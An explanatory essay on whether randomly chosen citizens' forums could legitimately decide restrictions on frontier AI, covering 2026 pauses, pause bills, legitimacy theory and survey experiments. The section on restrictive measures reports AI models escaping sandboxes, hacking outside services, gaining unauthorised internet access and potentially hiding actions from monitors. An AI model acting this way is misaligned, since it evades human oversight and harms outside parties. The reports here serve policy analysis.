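# Citizen deliberation on restricting high-stakes AI: legitimacy, design and evidence

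## What is a citizen deliberative forum, and which AI decisions are in question?

A citizen deliberative forum is a group of people, usually picked by lottery, who learn about a public question, discuss it and reach a considered judgement on behalf of a wider population. Governments have convened such groups on constitutional reform, climate policy and local planning. Some scholars and campaigners now want them to consider restricting frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies already withhold such systems from release, limit what users can do with them and interrupt their training, and members of the US Congress have introduced bills that would require a pause.

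Researchers often call citizen deliberative forums "deliberative mini-publics". In the usual process, described in *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), organisers draw members at random from a population, aiming to reflect its mix of gender, race, income, education and region. The members learn about and discuss the issue at length before writing joint recommendations to policymakers. The paper traces the idea to Athenian democracy and its revival to the 2010s, with Ireland's forums on same-sex marriage, abortion and gender equality among the best-known examples.

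### From invitation to response

A forum starts with a mandate, which is the question its sponsor asks and what the sponsor promises to do about the answer. Organisers then send invitations to a large random set of addresses. Most people ignore the invitation. From those who accept, the organisers choose the members by a second lottery, using quotas so that the group resembles the population in age, education, region and sometimes attitude to the topic. Selection by lot is called sortition. Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees commissioned to advise on reaching net-zero emissions, wrote to 30,000 households in 2019 and ended up with 108 members.

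The members then learn about the issue from briefings and introductory talks, which advisers with differing views ideally check beforehand. They hear from specialists, people the decision would affect, and advocates who disagree with one another. Members question these witnesses themselves, and in some forums they can ask for more witnesses. Most of the discussion takes place in small groups, where a facilitator tries to keep talkative members from taking over, and each group reports back to the whole forum. At the end, the members vote, agree on a text, or do both. Climate Assembly UK did all this over six weekends in the first half of 2020, and its report, *The Path to Net Zero*, came out that September.

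Finally, the sponsor responds, in good cases point by point and with reasons for whatever it rejects. Most forums give only non-binding advice. Kyi and colleagues imagine "consent assemblies" with a stronger role, which would decide for a whole population whether a company may collect people's data, including for training generative AI, and on what conditions. The design is speculative and untested, but a forum on frontier AI would have to be much like this if its members could refuse permission as well as comment.

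### Assemblies, juries, polls, consultations and surveys

Several kinds of public participation go by similar names, and news reports often blur them.

| Form | Who takes part | What they do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Often about 100 people, by lottery | Learn and deliberate over many days, sometimes over months | Written recommendations, usually with votes |
| Citizens' jury | Typically 12 to 50 people, by lottery | Learn and deliberate for a shorter time, on a narrower question | A verdict or short report |
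| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often of several hundred | Fill in a questionnaire, study and discuss the issue, fill it in again | A measured change of opinion, ideally against a control group |
| Open consultation | Anyone who chooses to reply | Comment on a published proposal | Submissions, which officials summarise |
| Opinion survey | A sample that resembles the population | Answer at once, without learning or discussion | Percentages |

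An opinion survey and a deliberative poll may use the same kind of random sample, but a survey records what people think when an interviewer calls. James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, wanted to find out what the public would think if it had a proper chance to consider the question. An open consultation can attract very well-informed replies, but the respondents select themselves, and on AI the people with the time and motive to write will often be companies, trade bodies and committed campaigners.

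The form of deliberation affects the kind of answer a sponsor gets. Participants in a deliberative poll rate options drafted by others and are not asked to reach consensus, while an assembly or a jury can write its own conditions. Restrictions on AI tend to consist largely of conditions (which model and users they cover, and what must happen before they are lifted), as the 2026 cases show.

### Restrictive measures in 2026

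A restrictive measure is a decision to withhold, delay, limit or pause the training, release or use of an AI system. The simplest is to keep a finished model off the market. For example, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September Reuters, following the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during internal safety tests.

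Governments can also hold a model back if they can find a law that applies. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report, relays a statement by the US congressman Ted Lieu that the Commerce Department had used an export law to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public for a time because of their hacking ability. Lieu, who called the manoeuvre awkward, was arguing for his own bill to create a more direct power, so his account is that of an interested party.

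A company can also release a model but restrict its dangerous functions to a few users. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to give only a small group of testers its full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A limit on who can reach a system, or on what the system can reach, is a containment measure. OpenAI imposed this one because of a capability threshold, a stated ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt once a model has it. The company sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. It already had preliminary evidence in August that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

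Pauses in training are harder to describe because the word "pause" covers decisions of very different scope. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI wrote that it immediately paused inference, the running of already trained models, in its research clusters for certain runs, including those that could execute code. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

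Another pause followed within weeks, when OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed both reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, got out of their sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run) and reached the live internet. The company then patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim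 than saying no route exists.

OpenAI chose the scope of this pause, ran the tests and judged the results good enough to resume. The public heard about the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after it happened (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had published the findings of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

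### The pause bills

Companies would not control the timing of a pause set by statute. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally covers any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules.

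The computing threshold is not especially high by current standards. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The pause has no fixed end date. Its length would depend on how quickly Congress funded the department and how quickly officials staffed it and wrote the rules, so opponents of AI development could use the budget to prolong the pause, and supporters could use it to shorten the pause.

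A licensing system would follow the pause. Companies would need authorisation to develop covered models and approval before deploying them, and the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or shut down, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Certain reckless violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

Separately from the pause, the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, but the wording of the ban has changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before they filed the bill, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The House bill, as The Standard describes it, refers to AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. Both versions also include systems able to disempower humanity. The difference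 between matching and surpassing is considerable because some existing models already do as well as professionals on many tests, so citizens would need to know which version they were considering.

Neither bill has become law. The Standard reports that the House referred its version to its oversight committee and the Senate sent S. 5493 to its commerce committee. Both bills were still there in early November. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the legislation "long odds" in September, when Republicans controlled both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate on 3 November, but that the shape of any action on AI is still unclear. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in January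 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The new majorities also fall short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto by President Trump, who has opposed restrictions of this sort.

Two narrower bills would give officials emergency powers instead of imposing a general pause. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As of mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its sponsor told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a hearing in November. The AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu's bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain a way to shut their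 systems down. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a full shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day, and that the bill covers models costing $100 million or more to train. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) concerns the building of data centres, not the training or release of models.

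### Who decides now

Companies now make most of these decisions. They write the safety frameworks, test their models against them and can revise them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, just as its models approached the framework's limits. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on input from external experts, who inside the company is responsible for managing risk, and how the framework may change.

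US federal law adds little. Congress had passed no general framework for AI by the summer, and Trump's 2 June executive order set up only a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. The order also rules out mandatory licensing before release. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each firm, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that ignored it would not break the law.

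The European Commission has firmer powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and under Article 101 it can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power to restrict or recall concerns a model's availability on the European market, so it gives the Commission no obvious way to halt a training run in California.

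No deliberative forum made any of the decisions described here, and on the public record none has decided a comparable case. Citizens have deliberated about AI in an advisory role, but a binding or even a formally requested verdict on a particular model or pause would be new, and in September 2026 it was still a proposal. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, calls for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the laboratories and national governments. Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

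Landemore and Tang begin with two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American laboratories and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if they slowed down, so the race between the countries gives the companies an excuse for their own. Landemore and Tang compare both races to the stag hunt in game theory, where hunters share a large prize if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the shared prize and settles for the hare only after losing faith in the others. If that is the right model, companies and governments would slow down once they were assured that their rivals would do the same. Outside evaluators with access to the laboratories can provide some of this assurance by verifying what each company does. But Landemore and Tang object that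 evaluators will not reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government, if the laboratories engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. They therefore look for a witness whom all sides could believe. Their argument depends on the players' motives, because a government that would rather win the race than share a slowdown has no reason to stop, however credible the witness.

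## Why would the judgement of randomly chosen citizens make a restriction legitimate?

Landemore and Tang want citizens to act as witnesses whom rival companies and governments could believe. But anyone who orders a company to stop training a model needs the right to give that order as well as credibility. Political philosophers call this right to decide normative legitimacy, and it gives others reason to comply. Perceived legitimacy is whether people regard a decision as fair and acceptable, which researchers can test with survey experiments. People can accept a rigged decision or resent a fair one, so evidence that they accept a decision does not establish the right to make it.

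A good safety record does not make a restriction legitimate. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) separates the question of whether an AI system behaves safely from that of what gives someone the right to set its objectives. Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, but the distinction also applies to normative legitimacy. OpenAI could have excellent reasons for restricting a model and still lack the standing to decide for everyone else how much danger is tolerable.

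The case for giving randomly chosen citizens a role has five steps:

1. A restriction imposes costs on some people for the safety of others.
2. How much risk to accept for a given benefit is a value judgement.
3. People who bear the risk have a claim to a say in that judgement.
4. A random sample that has deliberated shows what an informed public would think.
5. The sample's judgement therefore lends authority to the restriction.

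### Costs, risks and values

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, illustrate the trade-off with an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, would gain directly from access to it, but a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. Limiting the tool to designated users disadvantages researchers without access but protects everybody else. Patients need not lose much, because they can take the resulting medicines without using the tool.

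However, a restriction protects people only if it actually limits access. Seger and colleagues describe how Google withheld the code for a technique that copies artistic styles, and one person reproduced it in 11 days. Meta limited the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but the weights leaked a week later. A restriction that only partly works still burdens those who obey it, so its supporters have to show in each case that it provides some safety to weigh against that burden.

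Suppose releasing a model would bring a benefit B and, with probability p, cause a harm H. Someone who weighs only expected gains and losses would restrict the model when p × H exceeds B. Specialists can try to estimate p, but they have no special authority on how to compare H with B, which might mean weighing deaths from a cyberattack on hospitals against earlier cures for a disease. They also have no special authority on whether to decide by expected value, and many people would give up some expected benefit to avoid a catastrophe. A society's risk tolerance is the level of risk it is willing to accept for a given benefit, and experiments cannot determine what that level should be.

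Values may affect the estimate as well. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should demand before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. If he was right, citizens have some grounds to ask about the standard of proof. But some value judgements are wrong. If a forum voted to deny a medical model to members of one religion, nobody would be obliged to comply.

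Being greatly affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to a say in it. In Robert Nozick's example, four men propose marriage to a woman, and her choice greatly affects all of them, yet none gets a vote. One reply is that no suitor has a right to marry her, whereas bystanders do have a claim against people who expose them to a risk of death. With a sufficiently dangerous AI system, nearly everyone has such a claim. People who would lose income or a useful service under a restriction also have a claim, because the state would be coercing them or their suppliers. These claims support public involvement, but they do not settle whether a lottery should choose who speaks for the public, since a hearing, a right to object or an elected representative might satisfy them.

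### What a random sample can show

James Fishkin gives the most modest reason for using a lottery. He argues that a random sample of citizens who have studied and discussed a question gives an estimate of what the whole public would think under good conditions. The forum's verdict is then evidence about considered public opinion, which legislators can use as they use other evidence.

The judgement of randomly chosen citizens is an estimate of what an informed public would decide, and it can be wrong. Suppose that 60 per cent of an informed public would back a restriction. If members were independent random draws, a jury of 12 would fail to produce a majority for the restriction about one time in three, and an assembly of 100 would fail about three times in a hundred. Real forums can do worse, because the few people who accept an invitation may differ from those who ignore it in ways that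 quotas don't correct for. Members also influence one another, so a slanted briefing can shift many votes at once.

Another difficulty is that a person who would support a pause after six weekends of briefings has not supported it. Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to hypothetical contracts in political philosophy, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Fishkin's defenders can answer that they offer the forum's judgement as evidence and never claimed that it amounts to consent. That seems right, but the forum is then only an adviser, and someone else must supply the authority to act on its advice.

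In a 2012 essay, Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren put more weight on the trust of people outside the forum. Nobody can study every issue, so citizens rely on proxies such as parties, newspapers and interest groups, many of which have something to gain. Members of a forum resemble the public, have looked at the evidence and do not have careers that depend on the answer, so they are a reasonable proxy for a citizen who has not looked at it. MacKenzie and Warren add that a forum can guide officials on an emerging issue before any organised public exists, a use they call "anticipatory publics". By 2026 AI in general had many organised publics, but a narrow question, such as the conditions on which OpenAI should have ended its September pause, still had almost none.

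Landemore goes furthest in *Open Democracy* (2020), which argues that elections favour people who stand out, for instance through wealth or confidence, while a lottery opens power to ordinary citizens on equal terms. Her model is based on participation rights, deliberation, majority rule, democratic representation and transparency, with a body chosen by lot at its centre. The body's members are representatives who could make law, so the authority of a restriction they adopted would not depend on a guess about what everyone else would have thought.

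These accounts have different practical requirements. Fishkin's requires a large, unbiased sample. Publicity matters more for MacKenzie and Warren's, because proxies are no use to citizens who have never heard of the forum. Landemore's requires a law that gives the forum power.

### The problem of deference

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) that giving forums the power to decide would reduce the democratic legitimacy of the political system as a whole. She developed the argument in her book *Democracy Without Shortcuts*. Members of a forum learn things and change their minds, but most of the public does not, so the better the forum works, the less its final opinions may resemble those of the people it represents. If 75 per cent of an assembly voted to keep a model closed while 60 per cent of the public wanted it released,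 Lafont's objection would be that the public majority had to defer blindly, obeying a judgement they do not share and cannot control.

Fishkin concedes that a deliberative poll leaves most of the population unaffected, which Lafont thinks is the problem with such polls. Fishkin sees working with a small group as the solution, because its members can escape, at least for a time, the inattention that keeps the wider public from forming a considered view.

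Other defenders of sortition argue that the deference need not be blind. The Equality by Lot blog post *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) proposes pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so that the public could scrutinise bills when they reached the elected house. A forum can also publish its evidence, votes and the losing side's reasons so that citizens can decide how far to trust it. People already defer to legislators and regulators on matters they have never studied themselves.

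Lafont, in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, answers her critics by distinguishing political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference. Publishing everything helps with the informational sense and perhaps the reflective one. But it does little for a citizen who has read every page, still disagrees and cannot change the result, so publication alone does not answer the objection when a forum's verdict is final. If an elected body can reject the verdict, most of the objection no longer applies, and Lafont favours forums that equip other citizens to take part in the argument. The objection is also weaker against a short pause than against a permanent ban, because the public has time to catch up before the restriction becomes hard to reverse.

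A related complaint is that the members are not elected and cannot be voted out. Lafont rejects the label "citizen-representatives" and compares it with the populist notion that a leader embodies the people. In both cases somebody claims to speak for others because of who they are. Supporters of sortition can reply that jurors in criminal trials are not elected either, but a legislature set up the jury system and can change it, and a statute could authorise a forum on AI in the same way. Accountability is harder to provide, since members go home afterwards and face no election. The practical substitute is to make them give reasons to an elected body.

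A company cannot supply this authorisation by convening the citizens itself. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Such procedures can make how power is used fairer, but they do not justify Meta having that power. The same would be true of a forum that OpenAI convened to judge its own model.

### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

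In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes broader and deeper public participation in AI governance. He argues that such participation meets no real demand for legitimation, duplicates existing institutions, and uses resources in ways that create injustice. He also considers it morally short-sighted and the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the call for it.

His doubt about legitimation carries some weight when a company merely declines to sell something, since most business decisions need no democratic justification. It is much weaker when a government forbids a company to train a model, or when a company releases one that endangers strangers. The strength of the objection about duplication depends on the jurisdiction. The European Commission can already restrict a general-purpose model on the European market, whereas US federal law offers little for a forum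 to duplicate. Sortition partly answers the worry about resources, because the work, though demanding, falls on only a hundred people. There is still a danger that they will be short-sighted, especially about people who are not taking part.

Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. A forum that advised a regulator on risk tolerance would arguably do that, so he and the supporters of forums may disagree less than his title suggests. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally and identify eight arguments against democratisation that they consider plausible but mistaken. Part of the disagreement is over what "democratisation" means. Seger and colleagues distinguish the democratisation of AI's use, development, profits and governance, and note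 that a public with control over governance might well choose to restrict use.

### Legislatures, regulators and polls

A forum's claim to authority also depends on what else is available.

| Source of legitimacy | Who authorises it | Who can correct it | Main weakness when the issue is an AI restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected legislature | Voters | Voters, at the next election | Candidates bundle AI with every other issue |
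| Expert regulator | The legislature, by statute | Courts and the legislature | Expertise does not settle risk tolerance |
| Referendum | Law, then the voters themselves | A later vote | A yes-or-no question and no shared learning |
| Opinion poll | Nobody | Another poll | Quick answers that depend on the wording |
| Forum chosen by lot | Whoever has the power to set it up | Usually its sponsor | Most people took no part |

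Legislatures have the strongest claim to bind people, but elections reveal little about voters' views on a particular policy. In November 2026 Nevada's voters approved a voter identification requirement with 62.4 per cent of the vote and elected a governor who had opposed it (Byrne, 2026, *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results*). In an NBC exit poll from the same midterms, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (cited in Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*), but more people named other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided few votes outside certain local contests. A new member of Congress therefore could not honestly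 claim a mandate for any particular pause.

Polls isolate the issue better. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. These figures are lopsided enough to show which direction the public favours, but they don't show which models a restriction should cover or what would justify lifting it.

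A regulator can answer such questions, and it might earn acceptance by meeting Abiri's criteria for legitimate rule-setting. People should be able to recognise the institution that writes the rules, follow its reasons and obtain an impartial review. Agencies backed by statute and subject to court review can meet these criteria. They still have to choose a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which an activity may not proceed. A citizens' forum could advise them on that choice without taking over the technical work.

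### The data-centre votes

Referendums avoid Lafont's objection because every voter can take part. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures about data centres, which house the servers that AI systems run on. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 40 results in favour of limits: voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have supported them. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, reports a total of 46 out of 47 by 13 November, which includes six earlier votes that also favoured limits.

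Other published tallies differ, partly because some outlets wrote before counting finished. The morning after the vote, Engadget listed 45 measures, with 33 restrictions passed, six more on course to pass and no figures from five places. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) listed 41, with at least 33 decided in favour of limits. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, give 47, which matches the total for the whole year. They call all of them moratoriums, although Bonatesta lists only three as moratoriums. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, written after all the results were in, confirms 40 out of 41.

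Slade and colleagues put support for restriction at 77 per cent of 265,967 votes. But voting took place only where somebody had already got a measure onto the ballot, and more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* objects that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio. Bonatesta's breakdown implies that Ohio voters approved 15 restrictions and defeated six measures favourable to data centres, but about half of the contests were in Ohio.

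The votes are weak evidence of what people think about frontier AI. Local concerns included electricity, water, noise and land use, and someone may vote against a data centre because of its noise without objecting to the software it runs. The measures also ranged from full bans to advisory questions. Many set a limit of 25 megawatts, and National Law Review reports that critics doubt whether such thresholds have a clear technical basis. Voters could only accept or reject that figure, whereas an assembly could have asked an engineer about it and changed it.

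Even the exception, Harwood in North Dakota, is ambiguous. Its residents voted 325 to 105 against a measure requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large developments, but the measure would not have affected the data centre already under way there. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor, who opposed the measure, disputes that the vote was a simple referendum on data centres.

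Clarksville, Arkansas, broke the pattern on 1 December, when around 65 per cent of about 1,006 voters approved bonds for a $6.6 billion project. A state representative who supported the project told the Arkansas Advocate that residents had changed their minds after talking with neighbours, officials and the developer (*Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, 2026). An organiser of the referendum thought the developer's local spending, including $150,000 for the school district, had helped. Clarksville's voters deliberated, in a sense, but nobody made sure that both sides had the same chance to persuade them.

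The better-funded side does not always win a ballot measure. Ballotpedia's *How election results are made official* (2026) found that the side that raised more had won or was leading in 64 per cent of the year's statewide measures with reported contributions. This does not prove that money caused the victories, since donors may prefer popular causes. A small forum can be combined with a popular vote by having the forum study a measure and write a short statement for voters, as Oregon has done. The forum then acts as MacKenzie and Warren's trusted proxy, while voters still make the decision.

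### What would count as public buy-in?

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, makes public approval a condition for ending a restriction. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in", which it does not define. Under these terms, the ban would stay in place if nobody ever asked the public.

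Existing polls show support well short of buy-in, but few respondents can have been imagining a future in which scientists agreed that the technology was safe. A fair test would have to come after that agreement and describe the system, the safeguards and who would control it. "Strong" also suggests more than a bare majority. If 66 of 100 randomly drawn members voted to lift the ban, the 95 per cent confidence interval for support among an informed public would be about 57 to 75 per cent. Organisers who wanted to show two-thirds support would need a much larger sample or several forums considering the same question.

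Even then, the result would show what people think after deliberating, whereas "buy-in" ordinarily means that actual people have accepted something. The most defensible reading of "buy-in" probably requires several steps. Forums in several regions would first find large majorities for lifting the ban on stated conditions. The wider public would then have time to examine their reasons before a referendum or an elected legislature confirmed the decision. Polls could check that support lasted. This process would be slow, which supporters of the ban will see as a merit and developers will see as effectively a veto.

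### Can a national forum speak for people abroad?

A sample of Americans can be used to estimate what informed Americans think, but not what informed Kenyans think. Yet Kenyans might share the risk of a catastrophic release, and might lose the benefit of a useful model if the US government blocked it. Some philosophers hold that everyone a decision affects should have a say, which would make any purely national forum defective. Others reserve that right for people whom a law coerces. On this view, an American forum may advise on American law, but Americans still owe foreigners some justification for exposing them to danger.

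A national forum can hear witnesses from other countries, and its mandate can require members to count foreign losses, but it cannot speak on behalf of foreigners. Parallel forums in several countries, all considering the same question, would come closer to doing so and would show where countries disagree. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore expects some disagreement of this kind, contrasting a Western emphasis on privacy and precaution with a greater concern in Africa and India for development and control over data.

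Her plan has three tiers. AI chatbots would first consult people worldwide and produce a draft within months. Participants would then deliberate with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would lead to a global one. The result would be a set of principles with moral weight but no legal force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She proposes starting with chatbots because they reach so many people (OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026) and time may be short.

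Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since users of AI products may not represent humanity and the models that summarise their answers have their own biases. She defends it by noting that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them without declaring them void. The comparison supports improving a flawed process over time. It is weaker support for using the first draft to justify a restriction, because the excluded women had good reason to dispute those constitutions' authority until they were corrected.

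## Do people outside a forum accept a restriction more readily because the forum backed it?

A forum's support probably makes people who dislike a decision slightly more willing to accept it, provided the government does what the forum recommended. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show randomly assigned groups different accounts of how a government reached a decision and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the accounts. But people may react differently to a real decision than to an imaginary one.

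### People who lose

People who get the outcome they want tend to regard the process as fair whatever it was. A forum's backing therefore matters most for whether the losers accept a decision, and any restriction on AI will have losers. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) tested the effect on losers. It asked 1,309 Irish adults whether Ireland should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, paid for by higher taxes. Supporters then read that Ireland had rejected the scheme, and opponents read that Ireland had adopted it, so every participant was on the losing side.

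The accounts differed in whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision, and in whether a citizens' assembly had considered the scheme beforehand. In some versions the assembly had sided with the respondent but the final decision went the other way, and in others it had recommended against the respondent and the final decision followed its advice. Respondents then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision, from 0 to 10. The averages below are calculated from the published regression results.

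| Final decision | Role of the assembly | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | None | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Overruled | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament | Followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum | None | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum | Overruled | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum | Followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |

The third row corresponds to a legislature restricting a model on a forum's advice. There, the losers had both parliament and a group of ordinary citizens against them, yet accepted the decision more readily than losers who had only parliament against them. Across both ways of making the final decision, an assembly whose advice prevailed produced modest gains of 0.96 points in fairness and 0.58 in acceptance, or 37 and 22 per cent of a standard deviation. A referendum without an assembly also did better than an assembly without a referendum.

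The outcome was equally unwelcome in every version, so the procedure seems to have made a difference. Germann and colleagues found that changes of mind about basic income were equally common in all versions, which suggests that the difference did not arise because some respondents deferred to the assembly and stopped being losers. But their experiment had no winners, so it cannot show whether a forum makes up for much of the disappointment of losing. They think people are most likely to accept a decision when they get the outcome they want.

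Nearly all of the assembly's effect on ratings came from respondents with little trust in politicians. The effect was about as large among people with strong views on basic income as among those with weak ones. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since those who lose from a restriction may include committed users and developers. These comparisons use smaller groups, so they are less reliable than the main result. Inattention is also a concern, since 40 per cent of respondents could not correctly recall the final outcome, but the results were similar among those who remembered everything.

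Werner and Marien had found gains of a similar size in the Netherlands, in scenarios where parliament always did what the forum recommended. Their Dutch respondents saw the process as fairer whether they won or lost.

This evidence does not show that organisers need a lottery. In *The right kind of participation?*, Jacobs and Kaufmann found that people saw a process with a deliberative forum as more legitimate than one with no public participation, but no more legitimate than one in which participants selected themselves. A government that only wanted public acceptance might therefore do as well with an open consultation, which is usually cheaper. The case for choosing members by lot needs other reasons, for example the risk that companies and campaigners will dominate a consultation.

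### When the government ignores the advice

When an assembly in the Irish experiment sided with the losers and its advice was rejected, it still raised perceived fairness by 0.45 points but had no statistically significant effect on acceptance. Germann and colleagues had expected less resentment when voters rejected the advice than when politicians did, but they found no significant difference. On this evidence, a government that consults a forum and ignores its advice gains little, but is no worse off than if it had not consulted one.

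A larger Belgian experiment found that convening a forum can lower support if the government then ignores its recommendations. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, gave 3,102 people a scenario in which the government asked a forum for recommendations on transport and then adopted all, some or none of them. Other respondents read about the government making the same policies without a forum. Compared with this second group, support was higher when the government adopted every recommendation and lower when it adopted none.

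The two experiments may have produced different results because they measured different things. The Irish questions were about the process and the decision, while the Belgian measure of support also included judgements of the decision-maker. A citizen could accept a policy and still think less of a government that asked for advice and then ignored it. The Belgian sample was also more than twice as large, so that experiment could detect smaller effects.

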